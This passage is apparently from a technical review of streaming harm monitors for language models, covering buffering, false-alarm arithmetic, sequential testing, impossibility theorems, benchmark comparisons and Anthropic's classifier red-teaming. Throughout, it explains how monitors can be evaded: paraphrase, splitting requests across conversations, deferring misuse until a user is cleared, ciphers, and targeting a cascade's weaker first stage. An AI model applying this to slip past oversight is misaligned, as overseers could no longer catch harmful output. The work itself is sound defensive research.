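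A provider that buffers text has this ability. It can hold an answer about a medicine until the warning appears, or add the warning itself. If it buffers the whole answer, it can enforce any rule on it that its monitor can compute. A 200-token buffer helps only when the doubt is resolved within 200 tokens. If a correction comes 300 tokens after the myth, the provider again has to either stop a good answer or release the myth without knowing whether a correction will follow. No buffer helps when part of the message is in another conversation.

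*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) applied this theory to a text filter that a Singapore company runs in its own product. The filter looks for pairs of fixed patterns and blocks an answer once both members of a pair have appeared. Suppose the pair is the whole words "color" and "shape". When the text ends in "color", the filter counts a match, but if the next chunk begins with "s", the word becomes "colors" and the match disappears. A later "color" followed by a space is a permanent match. When "shape" then arrives, the rule is exact, but the filter has to apply it before the word is known to be finished. It withholds the chunk, although the next letter might have turned the word into "shapes", which the rule allows.

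Frost proved that the filter, which keeps a small running record, makes the same decision at every chunk as a program that rescans the whole text each time. The two never disagreed in 101,653 test cases. Unlike a fixed overlap between chunks, a running record can connect two parts of a pattern however far apart they are. But by the time the filter withholds "shape", the user has already read "color", so withholding the last piece is enough only if the earlier pieces are useless without it. The guarantee covers only patterns, not meaning, so a paraphrase gets past the filter, as Frost acknowledges.

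This kind of enforcement suits agents better than prose, because a tool call is a distinct step that the provider can hold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends the theory to tool-using agents and to monitors with limited memory. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that a monitor that observes every action and can stop any of them can perfectly enforce any rule that names the forbidden actions. A provider could enforce "never delete a file" this way, but enforcing "never send a manipulative email" would still require judging the text.

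### Why most alarms can be false

A real monitor only estimates whether a prefix breaks the rule, and when harm is rare, even small errors swamp the correct alarms. Suppose a provider handles one million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. On average it flags 9.5 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

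$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 500} \approx 1.9\%.$$

Perfect recall would raise this share to only 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 16%. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about a small computer network that logs a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be right. Lowering detection to 70% would reduce that only to 58%. With perfect detection but a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be right. His intrusion figures were assumptions, like the ten harmful exchanges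 here, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot, as long as harm stays rare.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what the provider does with a flag. Wrongly stopping 500 answers in a million interrupts one exchange in 2,000, which many providers might accept. Suspending accounts on the same evidence would punish about fifty innocent users for every guilty one. If people review every flag, they may stop trusting the monitor. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, and concluded that most would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. Other people's false alarms therefore help an evader, because they push the provider to raise the threshold or respond more slowly. A provider can now give the first review to a second model, which doesn't tire, but it may well flag the same harmless exchanges as the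 first monitor.

### Adding up weak evidence

If one flag proves little, a provider can wait for more. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies of this kind for computer networks, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The statistician Abraham Wald had already worked out how much evidence to wait for. His sequential test keeps a running evidence ratio, which is the probability of everything observed so far if the user is misusing the model, divided by its probability if the user is harmless:

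$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid \text{misuse})}{P(y_i \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th observation. The test raises an alarm if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, clears the user if it falls to a lower threshold, and otherwise continues to the next observation.

The upper threshold is the detection rate the provider wants divided by the false alarm rate it will accept. For a detection rate of 95% (a miss rate of 5%) and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 0.95 divided by 0.001, or 950. Every sequence of observations that ends in an alarm is then at least 950 times as likely under misuse as under harmless use. The probability of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities of these sequences, so it is also at least 950 times as high under misuse, which keeps false alarms to roughly the chosen rate.

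*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) used the test to detect port scans, which are searches for weak machines. A scanner doesn't know which machines exist, so most of its attempts to connect fail. The paper assumes that attempts succeed 80% of the time for harmless visitors and 20% of the time for scanners, so each failure multiplies the ratio by four and each success divides it by four. With a target detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the upper threshold is 99. Three failures in a row bring the ratio to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256 and sets off the alarm.

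On a day of traffic at Paxson's laboratory, excluding known worms and certain blocked services, the test caught 96% of scanners after an average of about four attempts. Bro's rule, which counted contacts up to 20, caught 15%. These figures probably overstate the test's accuracy. Nobody knew for certain which visitors were scanning, so the researchers labelled many of them by their share of failed attempts, which the test also measures. They describe their argument as "nearly circular". Most of the test's false alarms came from web crawlers and from proxies, machines that pass on many people's requests. Crawlers do scan sites, but usually for search engines. A provider would get similar false alarms from toxicologists and content moderators, whose ordinary work produces alarming text.

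The same arithmetic applies to a weak signal in a chat. If a signal is twice as likely under misuse as under harmless use, one occurrence is almost no evidence of misuse. Nine independent occurrences give a likelihood ratio of 512, and ten give 1,024, which exceeds 950.

In practice, ten signals may take a long time to accumulate, because exchanges without a signal count in the user's favour. Suppose the signal appears in 20% of a misuser's exchanges and 10% of anyone else's. Each exchange without it multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. By Wald's approximation, the test would then need about 140 exchanges on average to reach a decision about a misuser. A threshold of 950 also doesn't account for how rare misuse is. If one user in 100,000 is a misuser, fewer than 1% of the alarms will be right. An alarm would be as likely right as wrong only if the ratio reached about 100,000, which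 takes 17 consecutive exchanges with the signal.

The lower threshold also lets a user evade detection by deferring misuse. Jung and colleagues' program stops tracking a visitor once it has cleared them. If a provider did this, a user could ask ordinary questions until the test cleared them and then begin the harmful ones. The provider could instead keep every case open and never let the ratio fall below one, so that good behaviour could not offset later misuse in advance. But then even a harmless user who stayed long enough would eventually set off an alarm.

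### When the signals are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent within each group, meaning that one signal doesn't change the chance of the next among harmless users or among misusers. Signals from the same person rarely meet this condition. A toxicology student whose vocabulary sets off a monitor today will probably set it off tomorrow for the same reason. If ten signals all repeat the same information, the combined ratio is still 2.

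In a milder case, each signal after the first might be only 1.2 times as likely under misuse as under ordinary use, given the ones before it. Ten signals then give a likelihood ratio of $2 \times 1.2^9$, or about 10, and it takes 35 signals to reach 950. A provider that treated the signals as independent would raise the alarm after ten, with far more false alarms than the 0.1% it planned for. Token scores within one answer are especially close to duplicates, so ten high scores in a row are much weaker evidence than ten from unrelated conversations.

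Dependence can also hide misuse. Jung and colleagues point out that if a scanner's attempts alternate exactly between failure and success, the ratio keeps rising one step and falling one step, so the test never reaches a decision. An attacker who knows some of a site's working servers can mix visits to them into the scan. A chatbot user can find harmless questions to ask even more easily. Jung and colleagues suggest giving less weight to successes that don't fit the habits of legitimate visitors, which requires a model of those habits.

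The correct calculation uses the joint probability of all the signals, and estimating it requires data on how the signals occur together in real use. Jung and colleagues tracked each address separately and left out scans shared among several machines. Systems that pool evidence across accounts must estimate how the signals depend on each other and decide which accounts belong together.

### Why no filter can be perfect

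More data and better statistics can reduce a monitor's errors but, for some rules, can't eliminate them. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rule. This is because the filter would itself provide that algorithm.

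Generally, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it breaks a rule about what it does when it runs. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies to language models that write code. No filter can correctly sort every possible program into malicious and harmless.

The theorem has little bearing on everyday error rates. It assumes that texts can be of any length, and Amer and colleagues note that perfect filtering is possible when length is limited, since one could in principle list every text with its verdict. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that list would have $10^{5000}$ entries for texts of 1,000 tokens alone. Amer and colleagues also show that, for texts of unlimited length, every filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many errors, but this sets no minimum for the average error, because all the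 errors could fall on texts that nobody will ever request. They therefore advise policymakers to specify a tolerable error rate, for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary, instead of demanding that a system never produce certain content.

Glukhov and colleagues also have a result for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule a user gives it, that the user can undo the rewriting, and that the filter doesn't know the rule. They also require the filter to treat a rewritten forbidden text as forbidden. Any text could then be a forbidden one in rewritten form, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

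This conclusion depends on treating the mere possibility of a breach as a breach. A practical filter can allow text that reads as a bread recipe because it is almost certainly only that. The result also applies only to checks on the output alone, as its authors acknowledge. It does not apply to an exchange classifier that reads the user's instructions, unless the model and the reader have agreed on a code somewhere the classifier doesn't check.

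Their argument about fragmentation needs weaker assumptions. If a user can make requests in separate conversations and knows how the answers fit together, permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one. A filter that checks each answer separately can't prevent this even if it judges every answer correctly.

But the user may have to supply much of the knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs only single letters, which can spell any forbidden text, but only for someone who already has the text. In the most extreme version of the argument, a capable and compliant model can transmit anything through a filter that permits only two different answers, if no check on the requests interferes. Each answer carries at most one bit, so a text of 1,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, would take 8,000 answers.

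### Filters with limited computing power

A filter that is possible in principle may still take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved two main results about this, both assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Most cryptographers consider such puzzles plausible, but nobody has proved that they exist.

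Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompts concerns filters that run much faster than the model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that the harmful prompts make the model produce harmful output, but no filter of this kind can tell them from the innocent ones. The assumption about speed is realistic, because providers want filters that use much less compute than the model. The model itself may not be realistic, since the theorem shows only that some such model exists, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They also prove versions that cover stronger filters and need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but these require a model that cooperates with malicious users.

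The theorem on outputs covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer and may run for longer than the model, though still for a practical length of time. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no such filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. The standard represents what would happen if someone acted on the answer, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it while running.

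This theorem has little bearing on ordinary harmful instructions. If a reader could quickly extract the instructions from the answer without any secret knowledge, a filter could run the same procedure. The theorem applies to harm that nobody can foresee by efficient computation, such as a complicated business plan that has bad consequences many steps later.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their theorems don't cover probes, because probes read the model's activations. Probes might still fail, since a model could carry out a harmful computation without representing the harm in any form that a small classifier can detect.

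Ball and colleagues defend such constructions by recalling a programming flaw that many people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The case shows that a contrived weakness can become a practical one, but neither it nor the theorems indicate how often this happens. The theorems also leave out the resources an attack would require, which red-team tests can measure. Those resources matter because a defence can be useful even if all the proofs apply to it. For example, a sequential test has 8,000 chances to collect evidence about a user who needs 8,000 answers instead of one.

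## Benchmark tests of streaming monitors

Developers use benchmarks to estimate the error rates of real monitors, because proofs do not provide them. A benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts and answers that people or models have labelled harmful or harmless. Nearly all of these labels describe a complete answer, but a streaming monitor has to judge a prefix of the answer, which may be harmless even when the complete answer is harmful.

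### Whole answers and partial ones

If a developer copied the label of each harmful answer onto every token in it, the monitor would learn to flag harmless openings. Training only on complete answers also causes false alarms on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues, who built the Streaming Content Monitor in 2025, trained a classifier with 7 billion parameters on complete answers and then ran it on every prefix. The share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged rose from 7% on complete answers to 37% on prefixes, even though an answer in the prefix test counted as flagged only after ten high scores.

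Researchers usually combine both kinds of error in a figure called F1. It uses recall and precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The monitor in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, has 98% precision and an F1 of 0.94 when half the answers are harmful. Macro F1 averages this score with the F1 for recognising harmless answers.

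F1 falls when harm is rare. With 1,000 harmful answers among 100,000 harmless ones, the same monitor's F1 would be 0.46. Harmful answers make up 44% of FineHarm, the dataset behind the Streaming Content Monitor, so a monitor with a high F1 there could still raise mostly false alarms in real traffic.

### A label for every token

FineHarm contains 29,000 prompts with answers. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful tokens. These labels are crude, since the word "email" counts as harmful in a sentence about breaking into someone's email.

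The monitor is a small language model that scores tokens instead of writing them. It learns from both the token labels and the whole-answer labels, and a third part of the training keeps its token scores consistent with its whole-answer score. If $h$ is the monitor's estimated probability that the whole answer is harmful and $m$ is its highest token score, this part of the training pushes up $1 - h + hm$, which is low only when the monitor gives the whole answer a high harm score but gives every token a low one.

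In use, the monitor stops the answer at the $k$-th token it flags. As Li, Sheng and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They chose $k = 4$ for the main results. The flagged tokens needn't be consecutive and the count never goes down, so a long harmless opening can't offset later flags as it could if the monitor averaged its scores. But occasional false flags also add up over a long harmless answer.

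The monitor's three sizes reached macro F1 scores between 0.956 and 0.979. The smaller two came within 0.003 of classifiers of the same size that read the complete answer, and the largest beat its counterpart. The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Harmful answers in FineHarm are about 416 words long, so a typical user would see about 75 words. To use the monitor, the provider has to run a second language model alongside the first.

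These scores are less impressive than they look. Almost 99% of the harmful answers in FineHarm respond to harmful prompts, while most of the harmless ones respond to harmless prompts. Based on the dataset's counts, a monitor that judged only the prompt would get a macro F1 of about 0.78. The scores also record only whether the monitor stopped an answer, so stopping a harmful answer long before the harm counts as a success.

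### Doing without token labels

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, trained a monitor from whole-answer labels by assuming that a harmful answer starts harmless and turns harmful later. Their monitor, Kelp, reads the model's activations and keeps a running memory of the evidence, which it updates more strongly when a token is revealing. The main part of its training objective looks only at the two ends of an answer of $T$ tokens:

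$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{ce}(\hat{y}_i, 0) + \sum_{i=T-N+1}^{T}\text{ce}(\hat{y}_i, y)\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction at token $i$, $y$ is the answer's label (0 for harmless, 1 for harmful), and ce is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target. With $N = 10$, training pushes the first ten predictions towards harmless and the last ten towards the answer's label. Two smaller penalties discourage sudden jumps in the score and drops from harmful back to harmless. Between the first and last ten tokens, the monitor has to learn on its own where the score should rise.

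To test Kelp, its developers built StreamGuardBench, a set of 268,000 prompts and answers. Ten openly available models wrote the answers, so that Kelp would be tested on text from the model it was protecting. On one set of prompts, Kelp had an F1 of 0.846 when only its final score counted and 0.833 when a single flagged token was enough to stop the answer. The same design with ordinary training had almost the same F1 on final scores, 0.843, but only 0.509 when a single flagged token could stop the answer.

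Kelp adds 20 million parameters and about 0.4 milliseconds per token, or 1.9% of generation time. A small text classifier trained on the same data had an F1 score of 0.766 in the single-flag test. Llama Guard 3, a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters, beat Kelp with a score of 0.888 after training on that data, but it would need far more compute to run. Neither F1 score measures how many harmful tokens reach the user before the monitor stops the output.

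Another way to train on whole-answer labels is to give more weight to tokens that the monitor itself scores highly. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe trained this way, with a loss much like the weighted loss used for Anthropic's probes. A harmless opening then has little influence on training when the answer as a whole is harmful. Early in training the scores are mostly noise, so the method weights all tokens equally until the scores begin to differ.

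*NExT-Guard* starts from an existing response-level check, on the theory that such a check must already register signs of harm as it reads. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. For each feature $j$, the method records the highest activation in each example and compares harmful examples with harmless ones:

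$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}} + \sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two averages, and the denominator is the sum of the standard deviations, so a feature scores well if it separates the groups reliably. The method keeps about 32 features. At each token, it adds up their activations, weighted by $s_j$, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold. The method needs no token labels, but the underlying check, which has 8 billion parameters in the main tests, must still process the answer as the model writes it.

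*NExT-Guard* reports an average F1 of 0.843 for its own method on three sets of answers, against 0.745 for the Streaming Content Monitor and 0.732 for Kelp. The Streaming Content Monitor had scored 0.97 on the harmful answers in FineHarm, which means that much of its accuracy didn't carry over to other data. NExT-Guard's lead comes almost entirely from one test set, SafeRLHF, where it scored 0.888 and the best competing monitor scored 0.637. It scored slightly above the best competing monitor on one of the other two sets and below it on the other.

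Results on SafeRLHF also show why F1 scores from different papers are hard to compare. *NExT-Guard* reports an F1 of 0.632 on SafeRLHF for its parent check, while Yu and colleagues report 0.932 for what appears to be the same check on a test set of the same name. The two papers probably used different samples or different definitions of harmful.

### Marking where harm begins

A developer who knows where the harm starts in each training answer can label every token before that point harmless and every token after it harmful. Finding that point in many thousands of answers is difficult. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a token-level monitor that most later papers use as a baseline. The monitor's developers had a model continue each training answer from many prefixes, and placed the start of the harm at the earliest prefix from which most continuations were unsafe. The monitor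 in *Predict, Don't React* also learns from sampled continuations.

A label of this kind marks where harm becomes likely, which can be well before any harm appears. This and Qwen3Guard's reactions to keywords may partly explain why it stopped earlier than human annotators would have in *NExT-Guard*'s comparison. Producing these labels also takes a lot of compute, because a model has to write and judge several continuations for every prefix.

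In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) avoided this expense by using the finished Qwen3Guard monitor to mark the starting points for a new monitor, ToRA, which runs inside the model it protects. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For each new token, ToRA reuses these results in a second pass through the upper half of the model, with small trained adjustments.

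The researchers took 813 harmful answers in which the first unsafe sentence was already marked. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a separate set of harmless answers.

- ToRA caught 83.6% of the harmful answers, with a median delay of 5 tokens after the harm began. It added 3.5% to the time per token.
- Qwen3Guard caught 84.7% with a median delay of 7 tokens, but as a separate model of the same size as the one it monitored, it added 86%.
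- SingProbe caught 71.8% with a median delay of 7 tokens and added 1.6%.

Removing the labels at intermediate tokens sharply reduced the share of harmful answers ToRA caught, to 19.9%, but barely changed its F1 on complete answers. In a single trial run without Qwen3Guard's starting points, ToRA caught 85.0% but took a median of 25 tokens to react, so the starting points seem to help mainly with speed.

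Detection rates were much lower when false alarms were limited to 1%, at 59.5% for ToRA and 61.0% for Qwen3Guard. A large service might need a far stricter limit, but Zibakhsh and colleagues give no detection rates for one. At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, ToRA flagged 8.3% of harmless answers from another collection. The accuracy tests covered only one model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the low overhead depends on serving one user at a time, which leaves computing capacity idle.

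A benchmark can also favour one monitor over another depending on who or what marked the starting points. On SingStreamBench, a set of 210 answers from SingProbe's developers, SingProbe outperformed both ToRA and Qwen3Guard. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the same language model marked the benchmark's starting points and labelled SingProbe's training data.

### Judging by the sentence

A token-level monitor must often classify text in the middle of a phrase. SentGuard, built by Yu and colleagues, instead waits for a punctuation mark and holds the text in a buffer until the check is done. Because it also splits at commas, its "sentences" average only about ten tokens.

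Yu and colleagues made StreamSafe, a set of about 62,000 complete and partial conversations, to train the monitor SentGuard. They cut off harmful answers at several points around the first harmful sentence, labelling the earlier cuts safe and the later ones unsafe. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless answers at some point. On Safe-RLHF, the false positive rate was 15.2%.

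The table uses an average answer of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks. The detection figures come from tests on the WildGuardTest dataset, with Qwen3Guard as the token-level monitor.

| | Every token | Every sentence chunk | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 160 | 16 | 1 |
| Earliest stop | where harm begins | end of that chunk | end of the answer |
| Harmful text shown if the first possible check catches it | none or one token, depending on the order of checking and sending | none, because the buffer holds the chunk | all of it, unless the provider holds the answer |
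| Harmful answers caught within two chunks | 53% | 89% | none |
| Harmless answers wrongly stopped midway | 4.0% | 4.5% | none |
| Added delay | about 0.4 ms per token (Kelp) | 36 ms in total (SentGuard) | 36 ms in total (same monitor) |

The sentence schedule's large advantage over the token schedule here probably comes mostly from training. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on complete conversations only, it caught 61% within two chunks. Adding the partial conversations to the training data raised this to 89% without changing the schedule.

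If the model paused for every check instead of continuing to write, SentGuard's total delay would be 576 milliseconds. Above about 280 tokens per second, the model finishes a chunk before the check is complete. At 320 tokens per second, the total delay was 102.5 milliseconds.

A monitor can also read every token but require evidence from several places before it stops an answer. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that does this to avoid reacting to isolated keywords, and the probe improved detection by about 36% at a 1% false positive rate. A short harmful passage may not contain enough evidence to trigger this kind of monitor. To catch harmful answers only a few tokens long, *HaloGuard 2.0* stops at one token scoring at least 0.975 or at two consecutive tokens scoring at least 0.70.

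### How late the harm begins

A dataset can test deferral only if some of its answers turn harmful late. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes an initial training set in which only 3,122 of 144,721 harmful answers (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. By contrast, when Li, Wu and colleagues had a language model find the first harmful word in each of their answers, that word fell within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of cases.

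The two figures measure different things. HaloGuard's developers mark the start of the passage that makes an answer unsafe, so an answer that goes straight into forbidden instructions counts as harmful from the first token, even if the first alarming word comes later. Also, some of HaloGuard's answers came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to comply at once, while Kelp's came from ordinary released models, which may open with a disclaimer.

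Neither figure is evidence about long deferral. A harmful word at token 30 supports Kelp's assumption of a harmless start, but it hardly tests whether a monitor can still detect harm after thousands of tokens. FineHarm's harmful words are spread fairly evenly across its answers, but answers that are harmful throughout would produce the same pattern. In StreamSafe, SentGuard had flagged 99.8% of harmful answers by the sixth chunk, or roughly 60 tokens. Either the harm in these answers nearly always starts early, or SentGuard often stops them before it starts.

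Kelp's developers capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and the Streaming Content Monitor accepts at most 4,096 tokens of input. So neither benchmark can contain an answer that turns harmful at token 5,000, although current models can write one.

HaloGuard's developers tested whether a monitor had learned to use the answer at all. They gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A monitor that judged only the prompt would give both answers the same verdict and fail every pair, while guessing at random on each answer would get a quarter of the pairs right. The version trained on the first dataset got 13.9% right.

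The developers then added 106,043 answers built around that version's mistakes. About half of these were harmful, and 51% of the harmful ones turned harmful partway through. They trained the monitor further on this set and averaged the new weights with the old ones. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 0.728 to 0.836, and false positives fell by 38%. So training on answers that change partway helps even on ordinary test sets, though the improvement doesn't show how the monitor would handle a very long harmless opening.

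### What an average stopping point hides

The Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, but the stopping point varied widely. It caught about half of them in the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% in the first 30%, but in the worst case it stopped only at the end. A monitor that stopped 90 answers at 10% of their length and ten at 90% would also average 18%, but users would have read nearly all of those ten answers. If those ten are the deferred answers, a user who knows how to produce deferred answers can read 90% of the answer every time.

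Yu and colleagues average the sentence number of first detection over only the answers that a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches more answers can appear slower. Suppose one monitor catches eight of ten harmful answers in the first sentence and misses the other two, for an average of 1. A second monitor catches the same eight in the first sentence and the other two at sentence 11, which raises its average to 3.

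Counting from the beginning of the answer also rewards monitors for flagging text before any harm appears. If the harm starts in sentence 20, a monitor that flags only the harm fails any test of detection within six sentences, while one that flags a harmless keyword in sentence 2 passes. ToRA's evaluation avoids this by counting from the first unsafe sentence and checking whether the first flag falls inside the harmful passage. At the 5% setting, ToRA flagged 83.6% of harmful answers somewhere, and the first flag fell inside the harmful passage in 75.6% of harmful answers. But a median delay doesn't show how long the slowest detections took. For deferral, it would be more useful to report the delay separately for early and late harm, with misses included.

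### Nobody in the test adapts

The answers in a benchmark stay the same whatever the monitor does, so recall measures how often the monitor catches answers written without it in mind. A real user can try again after a stop and needs only one success. If a monitor misses 5% of harmful answers and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Real attempts aren't independent. A monitor that recognises the topic may stop all 20, while a user who learns from each stop may need fewer attempts to succeed.

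StreamGuardBench has the protected model write the answers, which makes the text more realistic but doesn't test monitors against anyone trying to evade them. *Segment-Level Coherence* goes somewhat further by testing its probe after training the model to use a cipher. Without retraining, the probe still ranked a harmful exchange above a harmless one about 99% of the time. This is encouraging, but it covers only one disguise, and a user or model could search for another that the probe handles less well. HaloGuard's developers attack their own monitors every week and record which layer should have stopped each successful attack.

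Fixed sets of single conversations also can't measure fragmentation. In FineHarm, for example, each item is one prompt with one answer, so a monitor that let through every piece of a divided request could still get a perfect score.

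## Red-team tests of classifiers in production

Red-teaming tests a monitor against people who change tactics after a refusal. A provider authorises them to attack its safeguards, often pays them for successes, and fixes the weaknesses they find. Anthropic has published the most detailed series of such tests on streaming monitors. The series covers Constitutional Classifiers, a system from 2025, and three redesigns completed by January 2026.

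### The 2025 system

The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, both trained on synthetic examples. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to permit and to block, and a language model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each kind. Other programs then translated the examples, paraphrased them or wrapped them in known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, Anthropic could change the list and generate new examples. At every token, the answer classifier predicted whether the complete answer would be harmful.

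The main worry was universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get past a system's safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs correct help with many steps, so one answer is of limited use.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to show a successful attack, but Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier flagged the answer.

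The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computation to run, so Anthropic trained new classifiers on smaller models. On 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, these cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Human testers spent their 3,000 hours on the stricter prototype, not these classifiers. Anthropic reports that participants in a bounty programme for this first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

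### Judging the prompt and answer together

Further testing showed that fragmentation and disguise could both defeat this design, because the prompt and the answer could each look acceptable to the classifier that checked it.

Anthropic's first fix was an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt before the model starts writing, then rechecks the whole exchange after each new batch of tokens. The system stores intermediate results, so it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt each time.

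When a classifier reads the whole exchange, its input includes the user's instructions for disguising text. This also helps it catch requests split into fragments, because once the model starts to answer, the reassembled pieces tend to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

To test the repair, Anthropic gave red-teamers eight forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model would supply. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to at least six questions.

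Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's version of the 2025 design, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the finders' estimates. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the 2025 design, because it used a larger model to check the answers.

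### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger model

Anthropic reduced this overhead with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the small classifier can raise many. In Anthropic's test, it sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

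The larger classifier receives only the exchanges that the small one flags, so an attacker just has to get past the weaker classifier. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red-teaming.

The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from newer models and better software, since the updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute to a third. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to process everything.

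Red-teamers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and none of the five worked on all eight questions. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

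### A probe that can ignore a harmless opening

In the final design, a probe replaces the small classifier. It reads the activations from every layer of the guarded model, joined into one long vector $\psi_t$ at each token $t$, and computes a raw score

$$z_t = W^{T}\psi_t + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers. For a model of 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

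During training, the method averages the scores over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Anthropic used $M = 16$. As in the twelve-token example, a single high score then has little effect, and a long harmless opening soon drops out of the window.

The harder problem is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose that two answers share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the score of the shared opening up in one case and down in the other, and the probe would settle on a 50% chance of harm for text that is entirely harmless. Anthropic's loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, avoids this by giving each position its own weight:

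$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{T} a_t \,\text{ce}\big(\sigma(\bar{z}_t),\, y\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the exchange, and $y$ is its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and ce is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The weights $a_t$ add up to 1 and are largest for the tokens the probe scores highest. The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on those tokens, and Anthropic used $\tau = 1$.

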